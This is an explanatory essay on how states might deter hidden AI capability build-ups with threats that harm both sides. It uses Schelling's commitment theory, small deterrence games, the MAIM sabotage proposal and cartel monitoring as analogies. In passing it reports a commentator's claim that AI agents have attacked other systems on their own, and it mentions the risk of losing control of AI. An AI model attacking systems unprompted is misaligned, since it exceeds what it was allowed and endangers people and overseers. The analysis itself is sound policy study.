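# Deterring hidden AI build-ups with threats that harm both sides

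## What is a hidden AI build-up, and what does it mean to deter one with mutual harm?

A hidden AI build-up is a gain in AI capability that a state or company conceals from its rivals. A rival that fears one can try to deter it by threatening to respond, but many of a great power's possible responses would hurt both sides. Nuclear strategists have argued about such threats for decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought the argument into AI policy in earnest when it proposed that states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

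A hidden AI build-up might begin when a state buys tens of thousands of advanced AI chips through a firm in a third country, under a licence that names a commercial data centre there. The chips arrive with their paperwork in order. Some months later, trucks carry most of them to an unregistered building in the buyer's own country, where engineers begin to train a model that they do not intend to announce. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a shorter version, in which a facility in Singapore acquires chips legally and reroutes them to China. By the time another government learns of the building, it must either live with the result or take drastic action that also harms itself. To deter the build-up, that government would have to make a threat before the trucks moved that persuaded the state to leave the chips where they were.

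The gainer is the state that diverts the chips, or is tempted to. The rival is the state that threatens to respond, and its response is the counter-move. A counter-move causes mutual harm when it damages the rival as well as the gainer. Either party could also be a company, and a foreign government may not care much whether it is dealing with a company or a state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, even though a private firm built it.

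### What a gainer can hide

Chips are the most tangible part of a hidden build-up. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, is expensive and bulky, and few firms can make the best chips. Hendrycks and colleagues put the correlation between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests above 95%, and they want governments to track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. They also think an undeclared data centre would be easy to spot in satellite images. If they are right, diverted chips would be easier to detect than the other parts of a build-up.

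An algorithm leaves no such footprint. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That averages to a factor of roughly two and a half each year. A developer that kept one year of such improvements to itself could therefore match competitors with about two and a half times as many chips. The measure is crude, since it tracks one old benchmark that is a poor guide to what models can do in practice. Still, a rival that only counted chips could underestimate the developer's capacity by about that factor without noticing.

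Such secrets can last for years. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that Britain's signals-intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, now a foundation of secure online communication, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature.

A finished model can also stay out of sight simply because its owner does not release it. This is not sinister in itself. The charts in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, separately mark when the company's staff got Claude Mythos Preview, a model in its Claude family of AI models, and when the model was released. But a rival looking from outside cannot tell, at least for a while, whether a company is doing a few weeks of ordinary testing or has deliberately kept its best system in-house.

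Outsiders may also struggle to see how much of the research AI systems do themselves. Two laboratories could own the same number of chips and sell similar products while one had handed far more of its research to AI. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may have essentially no way to see advances made inside a small data centre. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that public knowledge of automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and that these releases are patchy.

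### How fast a hidden lead could grow

The figures that the laboratories have chosen to release in 2026 are still striking. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labour.

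These numbers come from the companies themselves and measure activity better than progress. Anthropic built its index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report; Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. People were involved in every area of work that Anthropic measured. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and people there still decide which ideas to pursue.

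The figures are worrying because a lead could compound: if better AI speeds up the search for better AI, a lead of a few months could widen by itself, and if it were secret, nobody outside would react. Cunningham and colleagues consider two opposing effects. Better algorithms make AI more capable of finding further improvements, but researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. For what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency must raise the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, with no extra researchers or chips.

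They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. For the loop to feed itself, they estimate, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly calculate that the figure since coding agents arrived is about 9%, so nobody has yet shown a loop that feeds itself. But they think the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

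That result is somewhat reassuring, but less so when the build-up is *hidden*. The 9% comes from what companies have reported about how far AI speeds up their engineers. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories and the share of technical advances that AI produces among the biggest unknowns, and a developer with something to hide would keep those numbers secret. Faster research could also give a developer a lead even if the speed-up was not self-reinforcing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if fully automated research sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, though the tenfold figure is an assumption that nobody has measured.

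### What a lead might be worth

The strongest claim about AI leads is that one could give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest use the term for a position in which a state can get its way in every field of power indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of a "strategic monopoly", which they say AI might bring about through sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, or defences that can stop any missiles left after a first strike.

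There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would work. A nuclear-armed opponent needs only enough surviving weapons to do intolerable damage. The state seeking dominance would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below that level, and Patell and Guest note that this depends on a set of demanding technical conditions. They consider it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, and they cite Coates, who judges it unlikely even for a state that alone possesses very powerful AI. A lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that cripples infrastructure without weakening anyone's nuclear deterrent, is easier to imagine.

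But a government bases its decision to act on what it fears. Pruet and colleagues compare two situations for a state that is permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the state loses by attacking and can bear the consequences of waiting. If capability jumps abruptly and the leader quickly gains a decisive edge, waiting may look worse than war. They add that a state is less likely to strike early if it believes it has time to respond. Secrecy weakens that belief, because a government can't judge how much time it has without knowing how far ahead its rival is.

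### Denial, punishment and who pays

Deterring someone means persuading them not to do something they could do, by leading them to expect that it will not be worth it. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which means convincing them that the attempt would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means convincing them that the attempt would bring them too much harm to be worthwhile, even if it succeeded.

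The diverted chips can illustrate both denial and punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that calculate their location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. This is denial, because a gainer that knows its chips will shut down has no reason to divert them. The rival would be relying on punishment if it instead threatened to end all chip sales after any diversion. The diverted chips would still work, but the gainer would have to decide whether one secret model is worth losing every future shipment.

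Most everyday punishments do little harm to the punisher. A government that fines a chip dealer uses some of its officials' time and collects some money. The dealer has no reason to doubt that the government would impose the fine, so he mainly weighs the chance of getting caught. When a punishment would harm both sides, the side that gains from a hidden build-up can also doubt that its rival would carry it out. Even a ban on future shipments harms the country imposing it a little, because its own firms lose business.

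States would rely on a threat with such an obvious weakness mostly because penalties that harm only the other side are too weak. No court can collect a fine from a great power, and a sanction mild enough to spare the state imposing it will hardly outweigh an advantage that the other side believes is close to decisive. Measures that could outweigh it tend to harm both sides, through broken trade, retaliation or accidents.

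Mutual harm is therefore mainly a feature of punishment, although denial can also harm both sides. A rival that ruins a training run by sabotage denies the developer its model, but may suffer retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The nuclear version works by punishment, but much of what they describe for AI is disabling a project before it is complete. That is closer to denial, so the nuclear analogy is looser than the name implies.

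### The counter-moves, and what they all need

A rival might threaten four counter-moves. The first is sabotage, which ranges from quietly tampering with a training run to firing missiles at a data centre, and which risks retaliation or, at the extreme, war. The second is to cut off the supply of chips or the equipment for making them, which would lose the rival export earnings. The third is to race in return, dropping safety precautions to catch up. Patell and Guest mention that frightened governments might drift into such reckless development anyway, and Hendrycks and colleagues think competition could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, a disaster that would spread beyond the gainer's border. The fourth is to arrange the destruction of compute in advance. Under a 2026 proposal called mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD, each side would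 place its new compute where the other can disable it. This is the only one of the four that needs the gainer's cooperation.

Whichever counter-move the rival picks, the threat needs three things to work. The rival has to detect the build-up, it has to do so in time, and the gainer has to expect the penalty. Late discovery helps little, because once training is over the gainer can copy the model elsewhere, and destroying the original building would not remove the copies.

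The gainer also has to believe the threat. Patell and Guest describe a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries expect its maker to uphold. In game theory, they expect this because upholding the pledge would be rational when the time came. A threat of mutual harm can fail this test because, once the build-up has begun, the rival has to choose between living with it and hurting itself, and an earlier warning does not make that harm any smaller.

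The rival must also avoid punishing the gainer for holding back. If the gainer expects an attack or a cut-off whatever it does, holding back doesn't help it. Mistakes alone could create that expectation. If a state kept its chips at the licensed site but lost the data centre anyway because somebody misread an image, it would have no reason to comply again, and other states would draw the same lesson. This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

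The gainer will also want assurance that the rival won't use the pause to pull ahead and dictate terms. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise and find that it would be hard to make convincingly. A state on the verge of overwhelming power might gain more by breaking its promise than it would lose from any penalty, and the officials who made the promise may have left office by the time it has to be kept. A gainer that doubts the promise has a reason to divert the chips, however frightening the counter-move is.

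## When is a threat that also hurts the one who makes it believable?

Once the gainer has diverted the chips, a counter-move that harms both sides may only add to the rival's losses, so it is unclear why the gainer would expect the rival to carry it out.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) distinguishes two kinds of threat. A country that threatens to fight if someone attacks it is only telling others what it would want to do anyway. The puzzle arises when a country threatens something it would not want to do either before the event or after it. Schelling's later *The Art of Commitment* contrasts two British decisions. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had deliberated over whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over its attack on Poland was a matter of policy, and a government has to work harder to make others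 believe a threat of that kind. A threat to wreck a foreign data centre is more like the decision to go to war over Poland than the decision to fight on the beaches.

### A game in two steps

We can model the problem as a small game. The gainer moves first and either holds back or builds up. If it builds up, the rival either accepts the result or carries out the counter-move. We assume for now that the rival always sees a build-up in time.

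| What happens | Gainer's result | Rival's result |
|---|---|---|
| The gainer holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The gainer builds up and the rival lives with it | g = 4 | −L |
| The gainer builds up and the rival carries out the counter-move | −h = −6 | −c = −5 |

The figures are illustrative, and only their relative size matters. The counter-move undoes the build-up, so the last row gives each side's final result and is not added to the row above.

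We can predict what the gainer will do by working backwards from the rival's choice. If L = 8, the rival would lose 8 by living with the build-up and 5 by responding, so it would respond. The gainer sees that building up would leave it with −6 and holds back. Both sides end at 0, and the rival never has to carry out its threat. If L = 3, the rival would lose 3 by living with the build-up and 5 by responding, so it would do nothing, even if it had issued the same warning. The gainer predicts this, builds up and gets 4.

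The threat is credible when L is greater than c, regardless of h, the harm to the gainer. Raising h from 6 to 600 would make the counter-move more frightening but would give a rival with L = 3 no more reason to carry it out. A harsher counter-move will often also cost the rival more. Schelling remarks that a threat is too large only if its size stops people from believing it, which can easily happen when carrying it out hurts both sides.

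In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare also calls a threat "credible" if carrying it out would be rational. He separately requires "capability", meaning that the counter-move must leave the gainer worse off than if it had held back. The −6 in the table meets this requirement. Sabotage that only delayed a training run, leaving the gainer with 1 instead of 4, would not, and so would fail to deter the gainer however resolved the rival was.

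Zagare argues that a threat can deter without being credible. His model has a third step, in which the side that meets resistance chooses between fighting on and backing down. Suppose that 4 of the 5 points in c come from the gainer's retaliation. If retaliating would hurt the gainer more than backing down, it will back down, and the rival will lose only 1 by responding. Even a rival with L = 3 would then respond. The gainer will therefore hold back, as long as starting and then backing down would leave it worse off than never starting. The rival's threat deters the gainer even though it is not credible by Zagare's definition, because the rival would rather concede than fight to the end. The gainer also has a motive to make its own retaliation look certain, because that raises c back to 5.

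### When the gainer is unsure of its rival

In practice the gainer would not know L, which depends on how much the rival's leaders fear the AI that the gainer is building. It might think the rival has either L = 8, and would respond, or L = 3, and would not. Let q be the gainer's estimate of the chance that the rival responds. Building up then brings −6 with probability q and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 10q, which is negative when q is above 0.4. In general, the gainer holds back if q exceeds g/(g+h).

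The rival therefore doesn't have to convince the gainer that a response is certain, or even likely. If the gainer puts the chance at 50%, building up is worth −1 on average and it holds back. If it puts the chance at 30%, building up is worth 1 on average and it goes ahead. If that 30% estimate is accurate, the rival will respond three times in ten, and both will suffer.

Schelling derived the same threshold differently. He set the gain at 1 and the loss at X, and found that a threat deters if the threatener will carry it out with a probability above 1/(1 + X). Here X is 6/4, or 1.5, which again gives 0.4. The gainer's calculation is the same in both versions, but in Schelling's the threatener chooses the probability and commits to it, whereas q so far describes only the gainer's doubt about whom it is dealing with.

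What each side believes about AI affects both conditions. If the gainer expects a decisive strategic advantage, g might be 54 instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 54/60, or 90%. But if the rival also expects the gainer to win such an advantage, L rises too, and the rival becomes more willing to respond. If both sides expect AI to be decisive, and each knows the other does, the threat can still work because the gainer will expect an almost certain response. The situation is more dangerous when the gainer thinks AI will be decisive but believes the rival's officials regard it as ordinary commercial technology. The gainer will then go ahead, and if it has misread the officials, both sides will be harmed.

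Nobody can look these values up. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, concluded that because the estimates are subjective, successful blackmail is an art that takes more than logic. A rival that wants the gainer to believe its threat should insist in public that a hidden AI lead would be a catastrophe for it, so that the gainer raises its estimate of L. But this also advertises how valuable such a lead would be, and the gainer may raise its estimate of g.

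### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Writers on mutual harm often use two standard games. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, but if neither swerves, they crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed each other.

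The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). "Going ahead" means driving straight on or betraying the other suspect. Where only one player goes ahead, that player's number comes first.

| Outcome | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One goes ahead and the other holds back | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both go ahead | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in how a player ranks the two worst outcomes. In Chicken, a driver would rather lose than crash, and so will swerve if sure that the other driver won't. This is why it helps to convince the other driver that one's own steering has locked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect who expects betrayal still does better by betraying than by keeping quiet, so neither suspect gains from showing determination early. To cooperate, they need an enforceable agreement or the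 prospect of dealing with each other again.

A threat of mutual harm is hard to believe when the one making it would rather lose than carry it out. In the two-step game, the rival's preference depends on L. With L = 3, it would rather lose than join in mutual harm, like a driver in Chicken. With L = 8, it would rather join in mutual harm than lose, like a suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the gainer can expect it to respond.

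Nuclear strategists mostly modelled the Cold War as a game of Chicken, and Zagare thinks this led them into a contradiction. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve should drive straight on, so the outcome in which both swerve is unstable. He argues that to explain why neither superpower attacked, these strategists had to assume that states were rational when facing a threat of mutual destruction but irrational when making one.

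Commentary on AI has used both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Kluth's opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* first compares the United States and China, and OpenAI and Anthropic, to the two prisoners, because all of them would be safer if they slowed down together but each must assume that the others could cheat. He then argues that Chicken is the better comparison, with extinction as the crash. His reasons are that AI is changing too fast for anything about it to be stable and that AI agents have already attacked other systems on their own.

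Which game this is depends on whether a government would rather race and risk disaster than hold back and lose, and those alarming facts don't settle that. A government sure that a race would end in extinction would stop, even if its opponent kept going. One that thought the danger small, or defeat nearly as bad as extinction, would keep racing, and the two governments may not agree. Kluth hopes that the United States and China could switch to a third game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together and a hunter who deserts gets a rabbit. Each country would then have to value the shared benefits of AI more than winning alone. President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, suggests that the United States may not.

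### Binding oneself in advance

A rival with L = 3 can still make its threat believable if it changes its own position before the gainer moves. Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A driver in Chicken can win by speeding up until he cannot stop, if the other driver notices in time. In the two-step game, the rival needs an arrangement that adds more than 2, the difference between c and L, to its loss from backing down. Ellsberg calls this technique putting up forfeits.

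A legislature could try to commit the country to its threat by passing a law that ends all chip exports to any country that diverts them. Schelling also suggests signing a contract with a third party, or handing the decision to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat and bears none of the further costs. But governments can usually undo these commitments. Once the threat has failed to deter, both sides have reason to look for a way out, and a gainer that spots a loophole beforehand will count on the rival to use it. A national-security waiver in the export law would probably be enough of a loophole. Schelling found it remarkable that nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments.

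To leave no loopholes, a threat must state exactly what would trigger it. Schelling insists that the trigger must be a visible act, even if the act is unimportant in itself, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A rival worried about AI could name missing chips or an unregistered data centre as the trigger. It could hardly name an algorithm that exists only on a laboratory's internal servers, so the side gaining an advantage could keep improving its algorithms without triggering the threat.

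According to Schelling, the gainer's best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat. Secrecy helps, because the rival may issue its warning only after the project is well under way. The gainer might also commit itself to finishing the project. If it does so while the rival is committing itself to respond, both sides suffer the harm that neither wanted.

### Automatic responses, reputation and recklessness

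The rival could make backing down impossible, instead of just giving itself more to lose by doing so. Schelling observes that a man who visibly carries explosives that would kill him and any attacker may be safer if he has no control over them. A government could similarly build a system that cuts off the gainer's chips or attacks its computers without waiting for an order. But the system would also act when the rival had made a mistake. For example, the warning might never have reached the right people, or the gainer might have built nothing. An official could notice the error and call off the response, but an automatic system would still impose the losses of 6 and 5.

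An automatic response must also be proven, since it deters only those who know about it. Schelling notes that displaying a weapon to prove that it works may help an opponent defend against it. This is a particular problem with cyberattacks, because a state that demonstrates how it could corrupt a training run also shows the gainer's engineers which vulnerability to fix.

Reputation looks more practical. The rival can announce that nobody will believe its next threat if it lets this build-up pass, which gives it another reason to respond. If it then fails to respond, it loses whatever it would have gained in later disputes from being believed. But if the build-up leads to a decisive strategic advantage, there might be no later disputes worth winning, and a good reputation would then be worth little. A rival that expected this would already have a very high L and would hardly need the extra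 reason to respond. Reputation therefore matters more when the hidden lead is valuable but not decisive.

Schelling suggests building such a reputation in small steps. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over one misuse of funds may not convince anyone, since both sides would suffer, but it can cut the aid slightly after each misuse. A chip exporter could do the same, trimming the next quarter's sales whenever a shipment went missing. Each cut would do the exporter little enough harm that it could follow through, and a record of past cuts would make the next threat easier to believe. This works only if both the offence and the penalty can be divided into small steps. Chip diversion may well meet that condition, but a sudden breakthrough in algorithms would not.

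A leader might also make the threat believable by seeming reckless enough to carry it out however much it would hurt their own side. Zagare quotes Schelling's remark that it does not always help to be, or to seem, fully rational, but objects that a theory that lets states be irrational when convenient will support almost any conclusion. Seeming reckless also has a practical drawback, because a gainer may suspect that the leader would attack even if the gainer held back.

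### Leaving something to chance

All these methods try to make the response certain, or nearly so. Schelling's best-known idea, the threat that leaves something to chance, doesn't require that certainty. If a man in a small boat says he will tip it over and drown both passengers unless the other one rows, his threat is not very convincing. If he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the other passenger now has a reason to row. Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk that one does not completely control. He pictures the brink as a slope that gets steeper, on which either party may slip and drag the other down.

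The rival must actually do something that could get out of its control. If a rival with L = 3 only says that it "may" respond, it still has a choice, and a gainer working backwards will conclude that it won't. Schelling mentions false alarms, panic, misread intentions, and officials who use delegated authority in ways their leaders would not have chosen as ways this loss of control could happen. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe in MAIM could create this kind of risk, since it ranges from quiet tampering to missiles and neither government could be sure of stopping partway.

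The example shows why a rival with an empty threat might still win this way. Suppose an accident would hurt each side as much as the counter-move, with a loss of 6 for the gainer and 5 for the rival. The gainer has built up and stands to keep its 4, so it would accept a total accident risk of up to 40% before preferring to give up the project and return to 0. The rival loses 3 for certain if it gives way, so it would accept a risk of up to 60% to avoid that loss. If each knows the other's limit, the gainer expects the rival to outlast it and gives up early.

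However, that result is fragile. If the accident were a war that cost each side 100, the gainer would accept a risk of about 3.8% and the rival only 3%, so the rival would give way first. If neither side knew the other's limit, both might hold on while the danger grew.

Zagare and Kilgour (2009), in *Credibility and deterrence*, reject both firm commitments and the chance threat. They argue that firm commitments presume that states can bind themselves to irrational acts. They grant that the chance threat is consistent with rational choice, but only because its defenders assume that irrational acts happen anyway. The objection to firm commitments seems right when nothing has changed what the rival stands to lose, and weaker when a real forfeit has. The charge of irrationality is also weaker against the chance threat, because accidents do happen between armed states and a government can rationally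 run a small risk of losing 5 to avoid a certain loss of 3. A harder problem for the chance threat is that no government could calculate the risk of an accident nearly as precisely as in the example.

Brinkmanship would matter most after the rival had discovered a build-up already in progress. The rival would then be trying to make the gainer stop, which Schelling considers harder than persuading someone not to start. It often requires beginning the punishment and continuing until the other side complies. Beginning with the full counter-move would be pointless, because the rival would suffer all the harm to itself at once. Imposing a 1% risk of disaster each week gives the gainer time to give in. But the gainer must be able to end the risk by complying, and the rival must be able to tell that the gainer has complied. A state that dismantles one secret data centre can't easily prove that it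 doesn't have another.

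## Can a threat deter gains that may go unseen?

The game so far has assumed that the rival always sees a build-up in time to respond. In practice, a rival will sometimes miss one, so let d be the chance that it sees a real build-up in time. The gainer now suffers the counter-move only if the rival both notices and responds, which happens with probability dq. Replacing q with dq in the earlier calculation makes building up worth 4 − 10dq on average, so the gainer holds back if dq is above 0.4.

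If the probability that a rival responds to a gain it detects (q) is 0.8, its probability of detecting the gain (d) must exceed 0.5 to deter the gainer. If the rival is certain to respond, d need only exceed 0.4. If q is below 0.4, the rival could not deter the gainer even if it detected every gain, so better satellites alone would not help.

A harsher counter-move can make up for weak detection, because the threshold, g/(g+h), falls as h rises. If h were 36, dq would only have to exceed 0.1, so a rival with q = 0.8 would need to catch just over one build-up in eight. Economists make the same argument for heavy fines that are rarely imposed. But a harsher counter-move is also harder to believe, and it would be dreadful to inflict on a state that had built nothing.

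### When the rival punishes restraint by mistake

A misread image or a clerk's error can make an innocent state look guilty. Let f be the chance that the rival sees signs of a build-up in a state that is holding back. If the counter-move hurts an innocent state as much as a guilty one, holding back costs the gainer f × q × h on average. It therefore holds back only if

q·h·(d − f) > g·(1 − d·q)

The left side is the extra punishment the gainer can expect if it builds up. The right side is what it can expect to win from a build-up that draws no response. With d = 0.6, q = 0.8 and no false alarms (f = 0), the left side is 2.88 and the right side is 2.08, so the threat works. If f rises to 0.2, the left side drops to 1.92 and the threat fails.

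| Chance of a false alarm (f) | Gainer's average if it builds up | Gainer's average if it holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0 | Hold back |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.48 | Hold back |
| 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.96 | Build up |
| 0.3 | −0.80 | −1.44 | Build up |

The gainer expects to lose by building up in every row. At f = 0.2 it builds up anyway, because it expects to lose slightly more by holding back. The two expected losses are equal when f = 1/6.

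A rival can usually raise d by accepting weaker evidence, but that raises f too. With q at 0.8, the condition simplifies to 10d − 6f > 5, so offsetting a ten-point rise in f takes a six-point rise in d. Suppose a rival with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 orders its analysts to flag anything odd, and ends up with d = 0.75 and f = 0.45. It catches more build-ups, but 10d − 6f falls from 5.4 to 4.8, so its threat no longer deters.

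False alarms also have more time to occur than correct detections, because a build-up lasts for months while an innocent state may be watched for as long as the rivalry lasts. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, that state has about a 70% chance of at least one within five years.

### What an alarm is worth to the rival

The rival also has to decide whether to believe an alarm. Suppose it suspects 100 states, ten of which are building up. If the chance of detecting a build-up is d = 0.6, six of those ten set off an alarm. If the false-alarm rate is f = 0.2, so do eighteen of the ninety innocent states. The rival gets twenty-four alarms, and only a quarter of them are right.

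The rival loses 5 by responding, whether or not the build-up is real. If it ignores the alarm, it loses L if the build-up is real and nothing otherwise, an average of L/4. Responding is therefore better only if L is above 20. A rival with L = 8 had a credible threat when it could see everything, but now it would expect to lose 2 by ignoring an alarm and 5 by responding, so it would do nothing. It would respond only if alarms were right more than 62.5% of the time. If one state in ten is guilty, this requires a false-alarm rate below 4%.

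A successful threat makes this problem worse, because the more states it deters, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. If it deterred every state, every alarm would be false. A rival that knew this would ignore them all, so the gainer would have no response to fear. In a single encounter with L = 8, d = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the two sides would settle at rates where the gainer builds up about 36% of the time and the rival responds to about 83% of alarms. At those rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

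Doubling h to 12 would not reduce cheating in this balance; the rival would only need to respond to fewer alarms, about 56% of them. Cutting f from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce build-ups to about 12%. A rival that cannot commit in advance therefore gains more from accurate intelligence than from a stronger threat.

### How cartels deter secret cheating

A rival would deter more build-ups if it responded even to alarms it believed were false, but it is hard to see why a government would do that. Economists who study cartels have a partial answer. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high, and each member can profit by secretly cutting its price to sell more than its share. The economist George Stigler thought this was the greatest obstacle to a cartel that faced no threat from new competitors. When the market price falls, a firm may be unable to tell whether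 another member has cheated or customers have bought less.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how such a cartel could police itself. Several firms make an identical product. Each firm chooses its own output and sees the market price, but not the other firms' output or the strength of demand, which varies at random. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces only its restricted share. Once the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then resume cooperating.

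A firm that overproduces earns more immediately, but it lowers the price, which makes a price war more likely. The firms set their restricted shares so that, for each firm, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. No firm then cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak, even though every firm knows that the others have not cheated.

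Green and Porter explain why the firms go through with the price war anyway. A firm that kept its output low while the others competed would only lose money. And if the firms routinely ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risking a war, and the cartel would collapse.

Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly price reports, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. It would have about one war a year and spend a fifth of its time fighting, even if nobody ever cheated. They argue that these wars may hold a cartel together, although observers usually took repeated price wars as evidence that it was failing. In the same way, a chip cut-off that followed an honest mistake might be part of a working agreement, though the government that lost its chips would probably find that hard to accept.

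An agreement can also be too strict. Green and Porter report that a cartel of identical firms earns most if it gives up some profit in normal times, because it then needs fewer or shorter price wars. Two governments might likewise do better to allow each other moderate growth in AI than to demand a freeze. If the agreed limits cut what the gainer could win by cheating from 4 to 2, the threshold for dq would fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

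*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that an optimal scheme for identical firms in this model can use just two levels of output and divide all possible prices into two groups, so the firms would gain nothing from a finely graded scale of penalties.

### The railway cartel

*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Such cartels were still legal, so the committee could openly set official rates and give each railway a share of the traffic. But its members could offer discounts in secret.

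Porter's data cover 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886. They include the official grain rate, the tonnage shipped and whether the Great Lakes were open, since ships took much of the grain once the ice had cleared. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs could explain the movements in rates and tonnage without any switching between cooperation and price war.

Porter did not much trust the press reports of when the cartel had broken down, so he also estimated the dates from rates and tonnage. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compare the press dates, which give 203 weeks of cooperation, with Porter's estimates, which give 246. When they repeated his analysis using the press dates, rates at a given tonnage were about 44% higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars. Using the estimated dates,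 the difference was about 87%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the railways clearly lost a lot of money during price wars.

The cause of the price wars matters more for a theory of false alarms. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter. He tested four possible signs of cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the traffic. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that any of these signs set off a war, but found that unexpected changes in demand did. Their own work similarly suggests that surprises in the New York grain price triggered the wars.

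Other economists explain the instability differently. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, argue that the railways could foresee a fall in demand each time the lakes were about to open, and that full cooperation was hard to sustain just before it. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) emphasizes debt. The railways had borrowed heavily, while the members of an express company cartel in the same period were all creditors, and that cartel never broke down. Perhaps firms that need cash now care less about a price war next month. A government that expected the AI race to end in two years might be similarly impatient.

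Evidence from one cartel can't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that firms can keep cooperating through repeated rounds of mutual punishment and that price wars can start without anyone cheating. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied the records of a bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914. She found that its success depended a good deal on what information its members had and how well they could design rewards and punishments.

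### From cartels to arms control

Arms control has a similar structure, with weapons in place of output and intelligence reports in place of the market price. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) asked how well unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation could slow an arms race when each side was unsure what the other was doing. Downs and Rocke later treated arms control as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side keeps its word because it fears losing the other's future cooperation.

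The 1985 article separates several sources of uncertainty, all of which could arise with AI. A state might lie about its chips, or the rival's spies might miss a building. The rival might also see the building but misread what it is for. Control can fail too, as when a company or ministry builds something its government never approved. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, point out that cartels face the same problem with rogue sales staff. If the other firms can't tell a rogue employee from deliberate cheating by the firm, they have to punish both some of the time.

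Some of the conditions that make the cartel scheme work are missing when states monitor each other's AI. Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they all know when a price war has begun and why. A state that suspects a rival of a hidden gain relies on its own intelligence services, and because the rival can't see that intelligence, it can't tell an honest mistake from a pretext. The firms also know they will cooperate again in a few weeks, which two governments could not count on if a hidden lead proved decisive.

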